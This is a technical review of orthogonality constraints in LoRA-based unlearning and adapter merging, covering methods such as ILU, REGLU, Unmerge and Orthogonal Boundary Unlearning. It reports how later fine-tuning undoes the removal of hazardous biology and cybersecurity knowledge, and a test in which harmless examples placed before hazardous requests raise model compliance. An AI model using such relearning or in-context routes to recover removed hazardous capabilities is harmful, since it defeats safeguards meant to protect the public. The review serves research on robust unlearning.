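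Experiments on image generation suggest a similar limit. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined modules for different concepts, such as an object and a style, and guaranteed that the modules' outputs were strictly orthogonal. This did not make the concepts more separate. A weak penalty cannot be the reason, because the method enforces orthogonality exactly.

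The penalty in Xie and colleagues' experiment may still have been weak or badly aimed. They could test this by measuring the overlap on both sides after training, and by repeating the experiment with several penalty weights and random seeds. The undoing shares suggest that the interference lies elsewhere, since they varied from 9% to 80% between two tasks with the same overlap score.

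## 2025 and 2026: why updates with little weight overlap can still undo each other

Two updates can be orthogonal on both the input side and the output side and still cancel in the model's behaviour. For example, in a layer with two inputs and two outputs, a forget update of −e₁e₁ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0), lowers the first output's response to the first input by 1. A retain update of +e₂e₂ᵀ, where e₂ = (0, 1), raises the second output's response to the second input by 1. The updates share no input or output direction, so their inner product is zero. Whether they cancel depends on the layer's inputs and on how the next layer combines its outputs.

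| Input | Next layer reads | Effect of forget update | Effect of retain update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | First output only | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | Sum of both outputs | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | First output only | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | Sum of both outputs | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the last row, the input activates both updates and the next layer adds their effects, so the retain update restores everything the forget update removed. The forgetting lasts if the inputs don't activate both updates or if later layers don't combine their effects, but orthogonal weights don't guarantee either condition. The background example used the same pair of modules, and the "separate" retain module did no harm there only because the unwanted behaviour used just the first input and the first output.

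### The condition that does prevent undoing

Let x be the layer's input and c the weights with which the later layers read its outputs. A change Δ to the layer then changes the final result by

cᵀΔx = ⟨Δ, cxᵀ⟩

The matrix cxᵀ is the gradient of the final result with respect to the layer's weights. In the last row of the table, all four of its entries are 1. The forget update has a cosine of −0.5 with this gradient and the retain update has a cosine of +0.5, although the two updates have a cosine of 0 with each other.

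Orthogonality to the forget update therefore limits the retain update very little. If the forget update has a cosine of size φ with an answer's gradient, an orthogonal retain update can still have a cosine of up to √(1 − φ²) with that gradient, which is 0.995 for φ = 0.1. In a large model, where the gradient has billions of entries, φ may well be small.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, derive the corresponding condition for whole networks. Under a linear approximation around the pretrained weights, a task vector does not affect another task if it is orthogonal to the gradients of the model's outputs on that task's data. For unlearning, this means the retain update should be orthogonal to the gradients of the model's outputs on forget examples, not to the forget update.

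They turned the condition into a measure by squaring the product of each task vector with the other task's gradients and averaging the two results. They then added task vectors for pairs of image tasks in three CLIP models. Pairs that scored lower on this measure retained more of their accuracy, with correlations of −0.80, −0.84 and −0.61. The plots include both ordinary task vectors and ones trained with a penalty on this product, so the difference in training may account for part of the correlation.

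The penalty also improved subtraction. In the smallest model, subtracting a task vector lowered average accuracy on the target tasks to 6.7% with the penalty and 11.8% without it, at about the same ImageNet accuracy. In the largest model, the figures were 3.7% and 8.3%. The penalty needs inputs from the other tasks but no labels. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello et al., 2026) replaces even those inputs with an approximation of the loss's curvature. These subtraction experiments test whether forgetting spares other abilities, but not whether a later retain update brings the forgotten ability back.

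### How inputs keep updates apart

*Unmerge* builds on a property of ordinary fine-tuning that makes the role of the inputs concrete: a layer's task vector lies in the span of the inputs that the layer received during training. Each training example contributes a change of the form bxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and b depends on the error. If the retain examples have inputs x₁ to xₙ, the retain update is R = Σ bᵢxᵢᵀ, and its effect on a forget input x_f is

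R x_f = Σ bᵢ (xᵢ · x_f)

The effect disappears if every retain input is orthogonal to the forget input. Otherwise the retain update changes the layer's output on the forget example, whatever the angle between the two updates. Forget and retain questions in the same language and format will probably produce non-orthogonal inputs in many layers.

LoRA weakens even this protection, because a module's random starting matrix A does not keep orthogonal inputs orthogonal. After the first training step on an input v, the module's response to another input x is proportional to (Av)·(Ax). If v and x are orthogonal and equally long, the response to x is typically 1/√r times as large as the response to v, where r is the rank. At rank 16, that is about a quarter. The sign of the response to x is random, so it disturbs the forgotten behaviour without reliably restoring it. A also changes as training continues.

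### When the retain data teach a skill that the forgotten behaviour needs

Retain training can also undo forgetting because of what the retain data contains. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it both recalls the fact and produces the required format, and each succeeds independently 90% of the time. Accuracy is then 81%. If the forget update cuts the format success rate to 30%, accuracy falls to 27% while the fact remains in the model. Retain training on other questions in the same format can bring that rate back to 90% and accuracy back to 81%, without teaching the model anything about the fact.

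*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes one such mechanism. It divides the words in a model's answers into templates (generic phrasing that many answers share) and keywords (such as the names of authors the model should forget). Fine-tuning the unlearned model on data with similar sentence structure quickly restored the suppressed templates, and forgotten keywords then returned. Similarity of sentence structure predicted this recovery better than similarity of topic.

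This would fit the high share of undoing that Xie and colleagues found for entity recognition. It also means removing shared topics from the retain set may not be enough to prevent undoing.

### Unlearning and fine-tuning in almost opposite directions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied updates that oppose each other much more directly in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. (A different Wang and colleagues introduced O-LoRA.) They removed hazardous biology knowledge from the language model Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, news classification and sentiment analysis. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a term to the unlearning loss that discourages sensitivity to fine-tuning on one unrelated dataset, the GSM8K word problems.

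They tested ILU on top of two existing methods, RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget data as undesirable responses. Forget quality is 1 minus accuracy on the hazardous questions, so higher values mean more forgetting. The third column averages forget quality over three points during fine-tuning and over six fine-tuning tasks. The paper calls this average robust accuracy.

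| Method | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Average during fine-tuning | Share of forgetting undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36 | 0.37 | |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 31% |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0% |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 81% |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.65 | 9% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The 31% for NPO is a rough figure because NPO had removed little of the knowledge. On the MUSE news articles, NPO cut a verbatim memorization score from 58.40 to 2.53, but fine-tuning on a common-sense reasoning dataset raised it almost all the way back, to 57.27. With ILU, the score stayed at 0 after fine-tuning.

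To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues compared the directions of three updates: unlearning, fine-tuning the original model, and fine-tuning the unlearned model.

| Cosine between | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and fine-tuning the original model | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Unlearning and fine-tuning afterwards | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning the original model and fine-tuning afterwards | 0.16 | 0.36 |

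Fine-tuning after unlearning with NPO moved the weights partly back along the unlearning direction, while fine-tuning after ILU moved them almost at right angles to that direction.

The paper illustrates these relationships in a two-dimensional drawing, but it defines the cosines on the full weight differences. The ILU cosines support this, because they correspond to angles of about 130, 85 and 69 degrees, which three directions in a plane cannot form. In a plane, either the three angles would add up to 360 degrees or the largest would equal the sum of the other two.

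The value of −0.92 is still hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Wang and colleagues call GSM8K unrelated to the hazardous material because the two task vectors have a cosine near zero. Both statements can be true, since an unlearning update need not be the reverse of a fine-tuning update on the same data. But if the fine-tuning direction in the table comes from GSM8K, about 85% of the NPO update's squared length lies along the reverse of learning mathematics, and at most 15% can lie along the reverse of learning the hazardous material, which is NPO's actual target. Wang and colleagues do not name the fine-tuning dataset in this analysis, so this remains uncertain.

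The cosine of −0.92 is also far larger in magnitude than comparable measurements. Two random vectors with 7 billion entries typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), which compares an update learned from corrupted data with one from clean fine-tuning, finds cosines of around −0.1 in one setting and down to about −0.45 in another. An independent measurement would therefore be useful before other work relies on the −0.92.

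Even at face value, the cosines do not show how much forgetting fine-tuning removes, because that also depends on the lengths of the updates, which the paper does not report. A cosine of −0.41 cancels 41% of the movement along the unlearning direction if the later update is as long as the unlearning update, but only about 10% if it is a quarter as long. ILU's initial cosine of −0.64 also indicates strong opposition, yet on average its forgetting survived. Xie and colleagues found that up to 80% of unlearning was undone with very little overlap. The angle between two updates is therefore a poor guide to how much forgetting is lost, both when the updates are strongly opposed and when they barely overlap.

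### Strict orthogonality between image modules

Researchers who merge LoRA modules for purposes other than unlearning have tested orthogonality more thoroughly, with mixed results. In their image-generation experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained one module for each of 30 concepts and merged all 435 pairs. Their method randomly assigns each entry of a layer's output to at most one module, sets any other contribution to that entry to zero, and scales up what remains. This makes the two modules' outputs exactly orthogonal for every input.

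They compared this with a plain merge and with ordinary dropout, which deletes the same share of entries but lets the two modules overlap. Five people judged which of two images better represented both concepts, in 1,740 cases per comparison.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain merge or orthogonal merge | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| Plain merge or dropout | 84.0% | 16.0% |
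| Orthogonal merge or dropout | 52.7% | 47.3% |

The 81.3% preference was probably due to dropout, which lowered image quality by deleting half of each module's output. Dropout without orthogonality lost by even more. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of orthogonality, and there orthogonality did only slightly better.

The cancellation example shows that even this strict guarantee is not always enough. For the input (1, 1), the forget update produces (−1, 0) and the retain update produces (0, 1). These outputs are orthogonal, as Zhang and colleagues' method would require, but they still cancel when the next layer sums their coordinates. Their experiment contains no such opposition because they add every module.

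### Gains from orthogonality in merged classifiers

*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit. Its method, DO-Merging, makes small changes to trained LoRA modules to reduce the overlap between them, without using training data. It also merges the size and direction of each module's columns separately. An ablation on eight image classification tasks isolates the effect of reducing overlap.

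| Model | Average accuracy, plain merge | With orthogonalization only |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 74.06% | 76.90% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.94% | 78.07% |
| ViT-L/14 | 79.80% | 83.02% |

When Zheng and colleagues reversed the procedure and made the modules less orthogonal, accuracy after merging fell considerably. This is evidence that orthogonality itself helps merging, provided that the reversed procedure did not also damage the individual modules. They show that the normal procedure leaves each module's performance on its own task stable. They add all eight modules, each trained on a different task, so their results concern accidental interference between useful skills.

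OrthoReg, the method in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, works on each task vector separately. During fine-tuning it adds the penalty

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where ΔW is the update to one weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty pushes the columns of a single update towards unit length and right angles to each other. It never compares two tasks, but cosines between the task vectors fell as well.

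The paper attributes that fall to the fact that two independent random matrices with orthonormal columns are very likely to be nearly orthogonal to each other. This explanation is incomplete, because the typical cosine between random matrices with m rows and d columns is 1/√(md) whether or not their columns are orthonormal. A more plausible reason is that the penalty spreads each update over many directions, so that a few directions shared by several tasks no longer dominate it.

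OrthoReg raised the accuracy of merged models in every setting tested, for instance from 84.07% to 88.23% with full fine-tuning of the largest CLIP model. It also improved forgetting by subtraction in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the twelfth. In the smallest model, for example, it lowered average accuracy on the target tasks after subtraction from 25.05% to 18.55% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged.

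The largest gain is less certain. When the researchers fine-tuned only the attention layers of the largest model, OrthoReg lowered target accuracy from 24.85% to 14.67%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.42% to 75.40%. Without OrthoReg, ImageNet accuracy was still almost three points above the permitted minimum, so a larger subtraction might have closed part of the gap in target accuracy.

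In these tests the developer subtracts one task vector and adds nothing back. According to the paper, orthogonality "should not be seen as a direct cause" of disentanglement. Its supplement describes orthogonality in a pretrained model as evidence that disentanglement is more likely, but not a guarantee. The proof for OrthoReg does derive separate behaviour from orthogonal task vectors, but it assumes that the gradient for a typical input points in almost the same direction as the vector for that input's task. In the cancellation example, the gradient and the forget update are 60 degrees apart, ignoring sign, so the assumption doesn't hold and the conclusion fails.

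### Orthogonal outputs compared with orthogonal parameters

Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025) compared two kinds of orthogonality in *DYME*. Their system, DyME, prevents an image generator from producing chosen concepts, such as copyrighted characters. It trains a separate LoRA module to erase each concept and activates only the modules each prompt requires.

One constraint compares how two modules change the attention layers' outputs on given prompts, and discourages changes that point the same way. The other uses only the modules' parameters and is meant to cover every possible prompt. Liu and colleagues also tried the simpler rule BᵢᵀBⱼ = 0, which makes the modules' output directions orthogonal, as O-LoRA does. They measured how often a generated image still contained at least one of two erased concepts.

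| Constraint during training | Images with an erased concept |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| Parameters | 34.5% |
| Output directions (BᵢᵀBⱼ = 0) | 19.0% |
| Outputs on given prompts | 8.5% |
| Outputs on given prompts, and output directions | 8.5% |
| Outputs on given prompts, and parameters | 2.0% |

The constraint that used actual inputs helped far more than either constraint on the weights alone. Adding the parameter constraint to it helped further, but adding the constraint on output directions did not. This agrees with the cancellation example, in which the inputs partly determine whether two updates interact.

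Two details in the formulas complicate the comparison. As printed, the constraint on outputs favours opposite changes over orthogonal ones, because it rewards a cosine below zero more than a cosine of zero. The theorem behind the parameter constraint is also too broad. It requires a product matrix S to be skew-symmetric (Sᵀ = −S), which makes uᵀSu zero for every u, but uᵀSv can be non-zero when u and v differ. For example, if S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) give uᵀSv = 1. The guarantee therefore holds only when both modules receive the same attention-weighted input, which may be one reason this constraint did little by itself.

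DyME runs the generator with each active module and averages the predictions instead of adding the modules' weights together. When Liu and colleagues merged the modules or alternated between them, an erased concept remained in 53.25% of images on average, even with both constraints. All of the modules erase something, and the score for preserving other concepts is the same in every row of the ablation, so the experiment provides no evidence about combining a module that removes abilities with one that restores them.

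### Why a retain module differs from a merged module

Modules trained separately for different tasks overlap by accident, and making them orthogonal can remove that overlap. A retain module trained after the subtraction also learns to repair damage, and if a penalty blocks one way of doing so, the module can learn another.

In the two-by-two layer, all four weights contribute equally to the sum that the next layer reads when the input is (1, 1). The forget update lowers this sum by reducing the top left weight. If a penalty forbids the retain update from changing that weight, the update can still restore the sum by raising any of the other three by 1. Requiring orthogonality on both the input and output sides rules out changes to the first row and first column, but the retain update can still change the bottom right weight. If a larger sum for this input lowers the loss on the retain examples,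 gradient descent will raise that weight and undo the forgetting without violating the penalty.

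## 2026: constraints built from the retained data instead of from another module

An orthogonality penalty between two modules compares their weights but does not account for the inputs a layer receives. In 2026 several research groups instead ran a sample of retain data through the model, recorded which directions the data occupied inside a layer, and kept the forget update orthogonal to those directions. This requires no trained retain module.

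Xie and colleagues' constraint was meant to stop a retain module from undoing the forgetting, whereas the newer constraints are meant to stop the forget update from damaging what the model should keep. Of the four main methods, only REGLU also trains on the retain set. Unmerge, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning and UUE make only a forget update, so they have no retain update that could undo it.

### Estimating the retained directions from activations

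An activation is the list of numbers that a layer receives or produces for one token of text or one part of an image. Finding the directions that activations occupy usually takes four steps:

1. Run the retain sample through the model and record the activations h₁ to h_N at the chosen layer.
2. Combine them into one matrix, K = (1/N) Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of K. These are directions at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalue of each is the average squared size of the activations along it.
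4. Keep the strongest directions, either a fixed number or as many as it takes to cover a chosen share of the total, such as 95%. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the projector onto them is P = UUᵀ.

Suppose the retain data produce only two activations, (3, 1) and (3, −1). Then K has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the direction (1, 0) covers 90% of the total. A 90% threshold protects that direction and leaves (0, 1) free for forgetting, while a 95% threshold protects both and leaves no direction free.

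Researchers differ on whether to subtract the average activation before finding the strongest directions. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) keeps the average because a layer multiplies the whole activation, including the average. The code for *Unmerge* subtracts it. In the example, subtracting the average of (3, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The strongest direction is then (0, 1), so the projector no longer protects (1, 0), even though both activations are largest in that direction.

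The strength of the constraint also depends on whether the activations come from the layer's input or its output. If an update Δ satisfies ΔP = 0 for the input directions, the layer's output stays exactly the same for any input inside the protected subspace, however large the update is. Gradient projection protects the retain loss only for small steps. A constraint on the output side is weaker than one on the input side. For a retain example with output (2, 0), it still allows the update to add (0, 1), giving (2, 1). Retain outputs seldom use that second direction, but later layers may still depend on it.

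### REGLU: a penalty on the output side

In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) train one LoRA module BA on a joint forget and retain loss. Their method, REGLU, uses activations to initialize the module and to constrain its training.

For the starting point, they compute the matrix K separately for the layer's outputs on forget data and on retain data, and take a weighted difference:

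K_Δ = (1 − β) K_forget − β K_retain

The r strongest eigenvectors of K_Δ become the columns of a matrix Q, and training starts from B = Q and A = QᵀW₀. Subtracting the initial BA from the frozen weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged at first. Suppose forget outputs have an average squared size of 4 along one direction and 3 along another, while retain outputs have 4 and 0. With β = 0.5 the weighted differences are 0 and 1.5, so the module starts on the second direction, even though the forget outputs are larger along the first.

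Xiao and colleagues prove that, among updates that project the layer's original output onto r directions, this starting point maximizes the update's effect on forget data minus its effect on retain data, weighted by β. Without that restriction, the difference has no maximum, because whenever it is positive, doubling the update makes it four times as large.

During training they add the penalty

λ · ‖BᵀP_B‖²

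where the columns of P_B are the 128 strongest output directions of the retain data, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is O-LoRA's penalty with the retain data's directions in place of an older module's. It has the same loophole: training can lower it by shrinking B and enlarging A.

To compare methods at similar utility, Xiao and colleagues kept only checkpoints with at least 95% of the original model's utility and reported the one that forgot best for each method. On TOFU, they measured forget quality, the logarithm of a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, where 0 is the best score. With a bounded forget loss, REGLU averaged −2.4 on Llama-2-7B, compared with −11.3 for ordinary LoRA and −6.9 for FILA, which picks starting weights by estimating each weight's importance to the forget set. On the smaller Phi-1.5, REGLU averaged −4.4,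 LoRA −8.4 and FILA −7.4. With gradient ascent as the forget loss, REGLU was only slightly better than FILA on average, and FILA did better on the 5% forget set for both models.

The ablation uses Zephyr-7B and the WMDP questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Lower accuracy means more forgetting.

| Forget loss | Addition | Biology | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 64.7% | 44.5% | 54.6% |
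| Gradient ascent | None | 58.0% | 37.3% | 47.7% |
| | Starting point | 54.0% | 25.8% | 39.9% |
| | Penalty | 44.6% | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| | Both | 41.8% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Bounded loss | None | 54.9% | 39.5% | 47.2% |
| | Starting point | 51.2% | 36.7% | 44.0% |
| | Penalty | 54.0% | 36.1% | 45.0% |
| | Both | 49.7% | 33.1% | 41.4% |

Adding the penalty lowered average accuracy in all four comparisons, by between 2.2 and 7.3 points. A constraint that protects retained abilities can improve forgetting here because of the selection rule. If a given amount of forgetting reduces utility less, a checkpoint can forget more before its utility falls below the 95% threshold. With gradient ascent and the new starting point, however, the penalty weakened forgetting on cybersecurity, where accuracy rose from 25.8% to 28.4%. The results have no error bars, and the penalty adds a setting to tune, so part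 of the gain could come from choosing the best of more runs.

It is unclear how much the penalty changed the module's directions. Xiao and colleagues report an orthogonality score of 0.87 with the penalty and 0.82 without it, where 1 means fully orthogonal to the retain directions. They define the score as 1 minus the average squared cosine between the columns of B and those of P_B. But the squared cosines between each column of B and 128 orthogonal directions sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/128 and the score should be at least 0.992, which is higher than both reported scores. If they summed over the retain directions instead of averaging, the penalty reduced the share of B inside the retain subspace from 18% to 13%. For random directions in a layer with 4,096 outputs, that share would be about 3%.

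### Unmerge: a penalty on leakage into retained inputs

*Unmerge* starts from a model that someone has already fine-tuned on forget and retain data together. The resulting task vector T mixes what the model learned from both. The method looks for the part F that belongs to the forget set and subtracts it, without training on either set. For each layer, it builds a matrix Q_F of forget input directions and a matrix Q_R of retain input directions, with projectors P_F and P_R. It then writes F = BQ_Fᵀ, which is a LoRA module whose input side is fixed in advance, and chooses B to minimize

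‖(T − F)P_F‖² + λ‖FP_R‖² + γ‖F‖²

The matching term, ‖(T − F)P_F‖², is small when subtracting F removes the fine-tuned response to forget inputs. The leakage term, ‖FP_R‖², is small when F produces little output on retain inputs. The size term, ‖F‖², keeps F small in every direction. After solving for B, the developer subtracts μF from the fine-tuned weights, where μ controls the strength of the edit.

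The minimum has an exact formula. Let C = Q_FᵀQ_R, which holds the cosines between forget and retain directions. Because the columns of each Q are orthogonal and have length 1, the objective simplifies to

‖TQ_F − B‖² + λ‖BC‖² + γ‖B‖²

Setting its derivative to zero gives

B = TQ_F ((1 + γ)I + λCCᵀ)⁻¹

The formula is easiest to read with one forget direction and one retain direction. Let σ be the cosine between them, t the fine-tuned response to the forget direction, and b the amount to subtract. The objective is then (t − b)² + λσ²b² + γb², and its minimum is at

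b = t / (1 + γ + λσ²)

With λ = 1 and γ = 0, an overlap of σ = 0.1 gives b = t/1.01, so 99% of the forget edit remains. An overlap of 0.9 gives b = t/1.81, which leaves 55%. The penalty therefore hardly affects the edit along directions specific to the forget data, but weakens it along directions that both datasets share.

Most of the published image results use an approximation to this formula. The researchers start B at TQ_F and take 100 optimizer steps, which move each entry by at most about 0.1. In tests on six configurations, the exact formula did about as well as the approximation or better in five, once they had tuned its settings separately. In the sixth it failed, scoring 0.65 against 0.96 for the early-stopped approximation, on a scale where 1 matches a retrained model.

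### How much forget and retain inputs overlap

The researchers built the forget directions in two ways. One takes the strongest directions of the forget activations, as in the four steps above. The other trains linear classifiers to distinguish groups of forget activations from retain activations and uses the directions these classifiers find.

The overlap of a forget direction is the length of its projection onto 16 retain directions, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the five tree classes of CIFAR-100 as the forget set, the overlap was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and between 0.4 and 0.6 in the last block. At the final classification layer, it was 0.46 to 0.56 for the strongest forget directions but 0.08 to 0.20 for the classifier-based ones. A random direction in that layer, which has 2,048 inputs, would have an overlap of about 0.09.

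Early layers detect edges and textures that all images share, so an edit there affects how the network processes all of them. Leaving the first 35 or 40 of the 53 convolutional layers unedited preserved the forgetting and raised accuracy on retained and new images by 2 to 5 points.

An overlap of 0.5 means that a quarter of a forget direction's squared length lies inside the retain subspace. Xie and colleagues found that finished forget and retain modules shared only 1% to 2% of their output directions. The models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but two datasets can share many features even when modules trained on such data look nearly orthogonal.

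### The leakage penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain

The main measure in these experiments is the tug-of-war score. It multiplies three factors, one each for the forget, retain and test images. Each factor is 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the unlearned model and a retrained model. The table gives averages over three groups of CIFAR-100 classes, for a model that started from pretrained weights.

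| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Tug-of-war score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 1 |
| Negated task vector | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% | 0.858 |
| NegMerge | 3.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% | 0.860 |
| SalUn | 6.1% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 0.937 |
| Unmerge, strongest directions | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% | 0.985 |

The researchers then removed terms from the objective and retuned the strength μ for each version. Without retuning, a penalty could appear to help merely by making the edit smaller. The scores are for the tree classes.

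| Starting weights | Forget directions | Matching term only | With size term | With leakage term | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Strongest | 0.462 | 0.498 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Random | Classifier, by cluster | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| Random | Classifier, by class | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Pretrained | Strongest | 0.480 | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Pretrained | Classifier, by cluster | 0.616 | 0.690 | 0.978 | 0.970 |
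| Pretrained | Classifier, by class | 0.809 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.946 |

Adding only the leakage term achieved at least 88% of the full objective's improvement in every row. It helped most with the strongest forget directions, which overlap most with the retain data. Without it, the edit either spared too much of the forget set or destroyed accuracy on retained images. These are single runs on one forget set, but the differences of up to 0.5 are far larger than the full method's variation of about 0.01 to 0.02 between random seeds.

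This is the clearest evidence that orthogonality can help unlearning. The evidence concerns damage to retained abilities, and the constraint acts on directions taken from data that the model processes.

### Soft penalty or hard projection

A hard projection would completely remove the part of each forget direction that overlaps with the retained data. *Unmerge* argues for a soft penalty because the two datasets often share directions, and discarding all the shared ones may leave too little for forgetting. The table compares the two constraints in the one-direction case, assuming λ = 1, γ = 0 and an edit of size 1 before any constraint. A hard projection keeps a fraction 1 − σ² of the edit's effect on the forget direction.

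| Overlap σ | Forget edit left, soft | Forget edit left, hard | Response to retain direction, soft | Response to retain direction, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 55% | 19% | 0.50 | 0 |

At an overlap of 0.9, the soft penalty keeps almost three times as much of the edit, but the edit's effect on the retain direction is still more than half its original strength of 0.90. Even a very large λ does not turn the penalty into a hard projection, because F can only use the directions in Q_F. The penalty therefore shrinks a shared direction towards zero, whereas a projection tilts it away from the retain data.

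The soft version did better in the image experiments. A projection method by Kodge and colleagues, which removes the shared part of the forget directions, averaged 0.962 on the CIFAR-100 test with pretrained weights, close to Unmerge's 0.985. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it trailed Unmerge's best version by 0.17 to 0.35. But it also edits every layer and acts on the full weights instead of the task vector, so the gap cannot be attributed to its hard constraint alone.

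The result for language was the opposite. The researchers tried to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors. The strongest forget directions had an average overlap of 0.87 to 0.91 with the retain directions, and the soft edit lowered the probability of correct answers about both forgotten and retained authors. The edit became selective when they used a hard projection, which removed the 1,024 strongest retain directions before choosing any forget directions, and set λ to 0. The TOFU test could no longer distinguish the edited model from a retrained one at the 5% level (p = 0.131), and utility was 0.630, compared with 0.650 for the retrained model.

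RMU reached a p-value of 0.094 and a utility of 0.633. The researchers tuned their own method lightly, using the retrained model as a guide, but ran RMU at its default settings, so the comparison shows only that the projected edit is competitive. The projected edit also required μ = 64, compared with at most 2.5 for images. The task vector is small along the directions that remain after the projection, so an edit this large pushes the model well beyond undoing its fine-tuning.

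### Requests that Unmerge cannot separate

Unmerge removes what the forget examples have in common, so it fails if the retain examples have the same thing in common. The researchers tested this by asking a classifier to forget 2,500 random images from all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on forget and retain images fell together at every strength. With pretrained weights, matching the retrained model's accuracy on the forget images lowered accuracy on the retain images by 13 points.

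In another test, the model had to forget half of the training images of each tree class and keep the other half. The table shows results for a model trained from random weights. Random Label, an older method, trains the model on wrong labels for the forget images.

| Model | Forgotten half | Retained half | New tree images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% |
| Retrained | 70.6% | 99.9% | 66.4% |
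| Unmerge, strongest directions | 72.1% | 72.4% | 45.8% |
| Random Label | 88.7% | 99.9% | 67.4% |

Unmerge forgot both halves equally. Its tug-of-war score was still 0.967, because the retained half makes up only 2.6% of the retain set and barely affects average retain accuracy. An overall retain score can therefore hide damage to the data most similar to the forget set.

The researchers propose a separability score that a developer can compute before editing. It is the share of the forget activations' variance that the forget directions capture, multiplied by 1 minus those directions' average overlap with the retain directions. The score was 0.17 for the whole tree classes and 0.07 for random images, so it correctly marked the random request as a bad one. But it was also 0.17 for the half-classes, where the edit could not separate forget images from retain images. The score can show that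 a request contains a concept the method can remove, but a developer must still check whether the retain set contains the same concept.

### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning: projecting the input before the LoRA module

Ronchetti applies a hard projection to dual-use subjects such as cybersecurity, where harmless and hazardous questions share most of their vocabulary. The protected directions come from harmless questions chosen to resemble the hazardous ones, instead of from general text. The layer then computes

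h_out = W₀h + sBA(I − P)h

where s is a fixed scaling factor and P projects onto the harmless input directions. The module never receives the protected part of the input, so it cannot respond to it. Ronchetti keeps enough directions to cover a chosen share of the harmless activations' squared size. At 95%, on average up to 5% of the squared size still reaches the module.

Ronchetti tested the method on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, editing the attention output in the last quarter of the layers. Training raises the prediction loss on hazardous cybersecurity texts up to a limit and uses no retain loss. A second version, which needs no training, finds the main directions of hazardous activations and removes the layer's response to their unprotected part.

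With 100 harmless questions, protecting 95% took up only 8.0% of the dimensions in these layers. Ronchetti concludes that enough room remains for unlearning, but the number of free dimensions is a poor guide to this. Unlearning depends on how much of the *hazardous* activations lies outside the protected subspace, which could be very little when the two kinds of question are so similar. The protected subspace also grows with the sample, rising in the models' middle and later layers from 4.0% of the dimensions with 10 questions to 26.6% with 500.

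The method changed refusals more than knowledge. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share of hazardous requests that the model answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Two other models lost less than one point on those questions. Granite-4.2-3B's accuracy on them fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

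The models kept answering nearly all harmless questions throughout. This measure records only whether a model complies, so it does not detect worse answers. Granite still answered 99.8% of the harmless questions after losing 20 points on MMLU.

Ronchetti ran a control without the projection on Qwen3.5-4B. Some tests placed one, two or four harmless questions and their answers before the hazardous request to see whether this would get the model to answer it.

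| Version | No examples | One example | Two examples | Four examples | Change in harmless compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9% | 37.4% | 19.3% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| LoRA with projection | 1.5% | 15.8% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| LoRA without projection | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The projection helped when the hazardous request came alone, but in the other three tests the unprojected module suppressed hazardous answers far better. Ronchetti suggests that the unprojected module did this by damaging the model's ability to process the harmless examples. That is possible, but compliance with harmless requests was unchanged in both versions, and the comparison doesn't include an MMLU score for the unprojected one. The control therefore provides no evidence that the projection protected anything.

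### UUE: a closed-form edit in the near-null space

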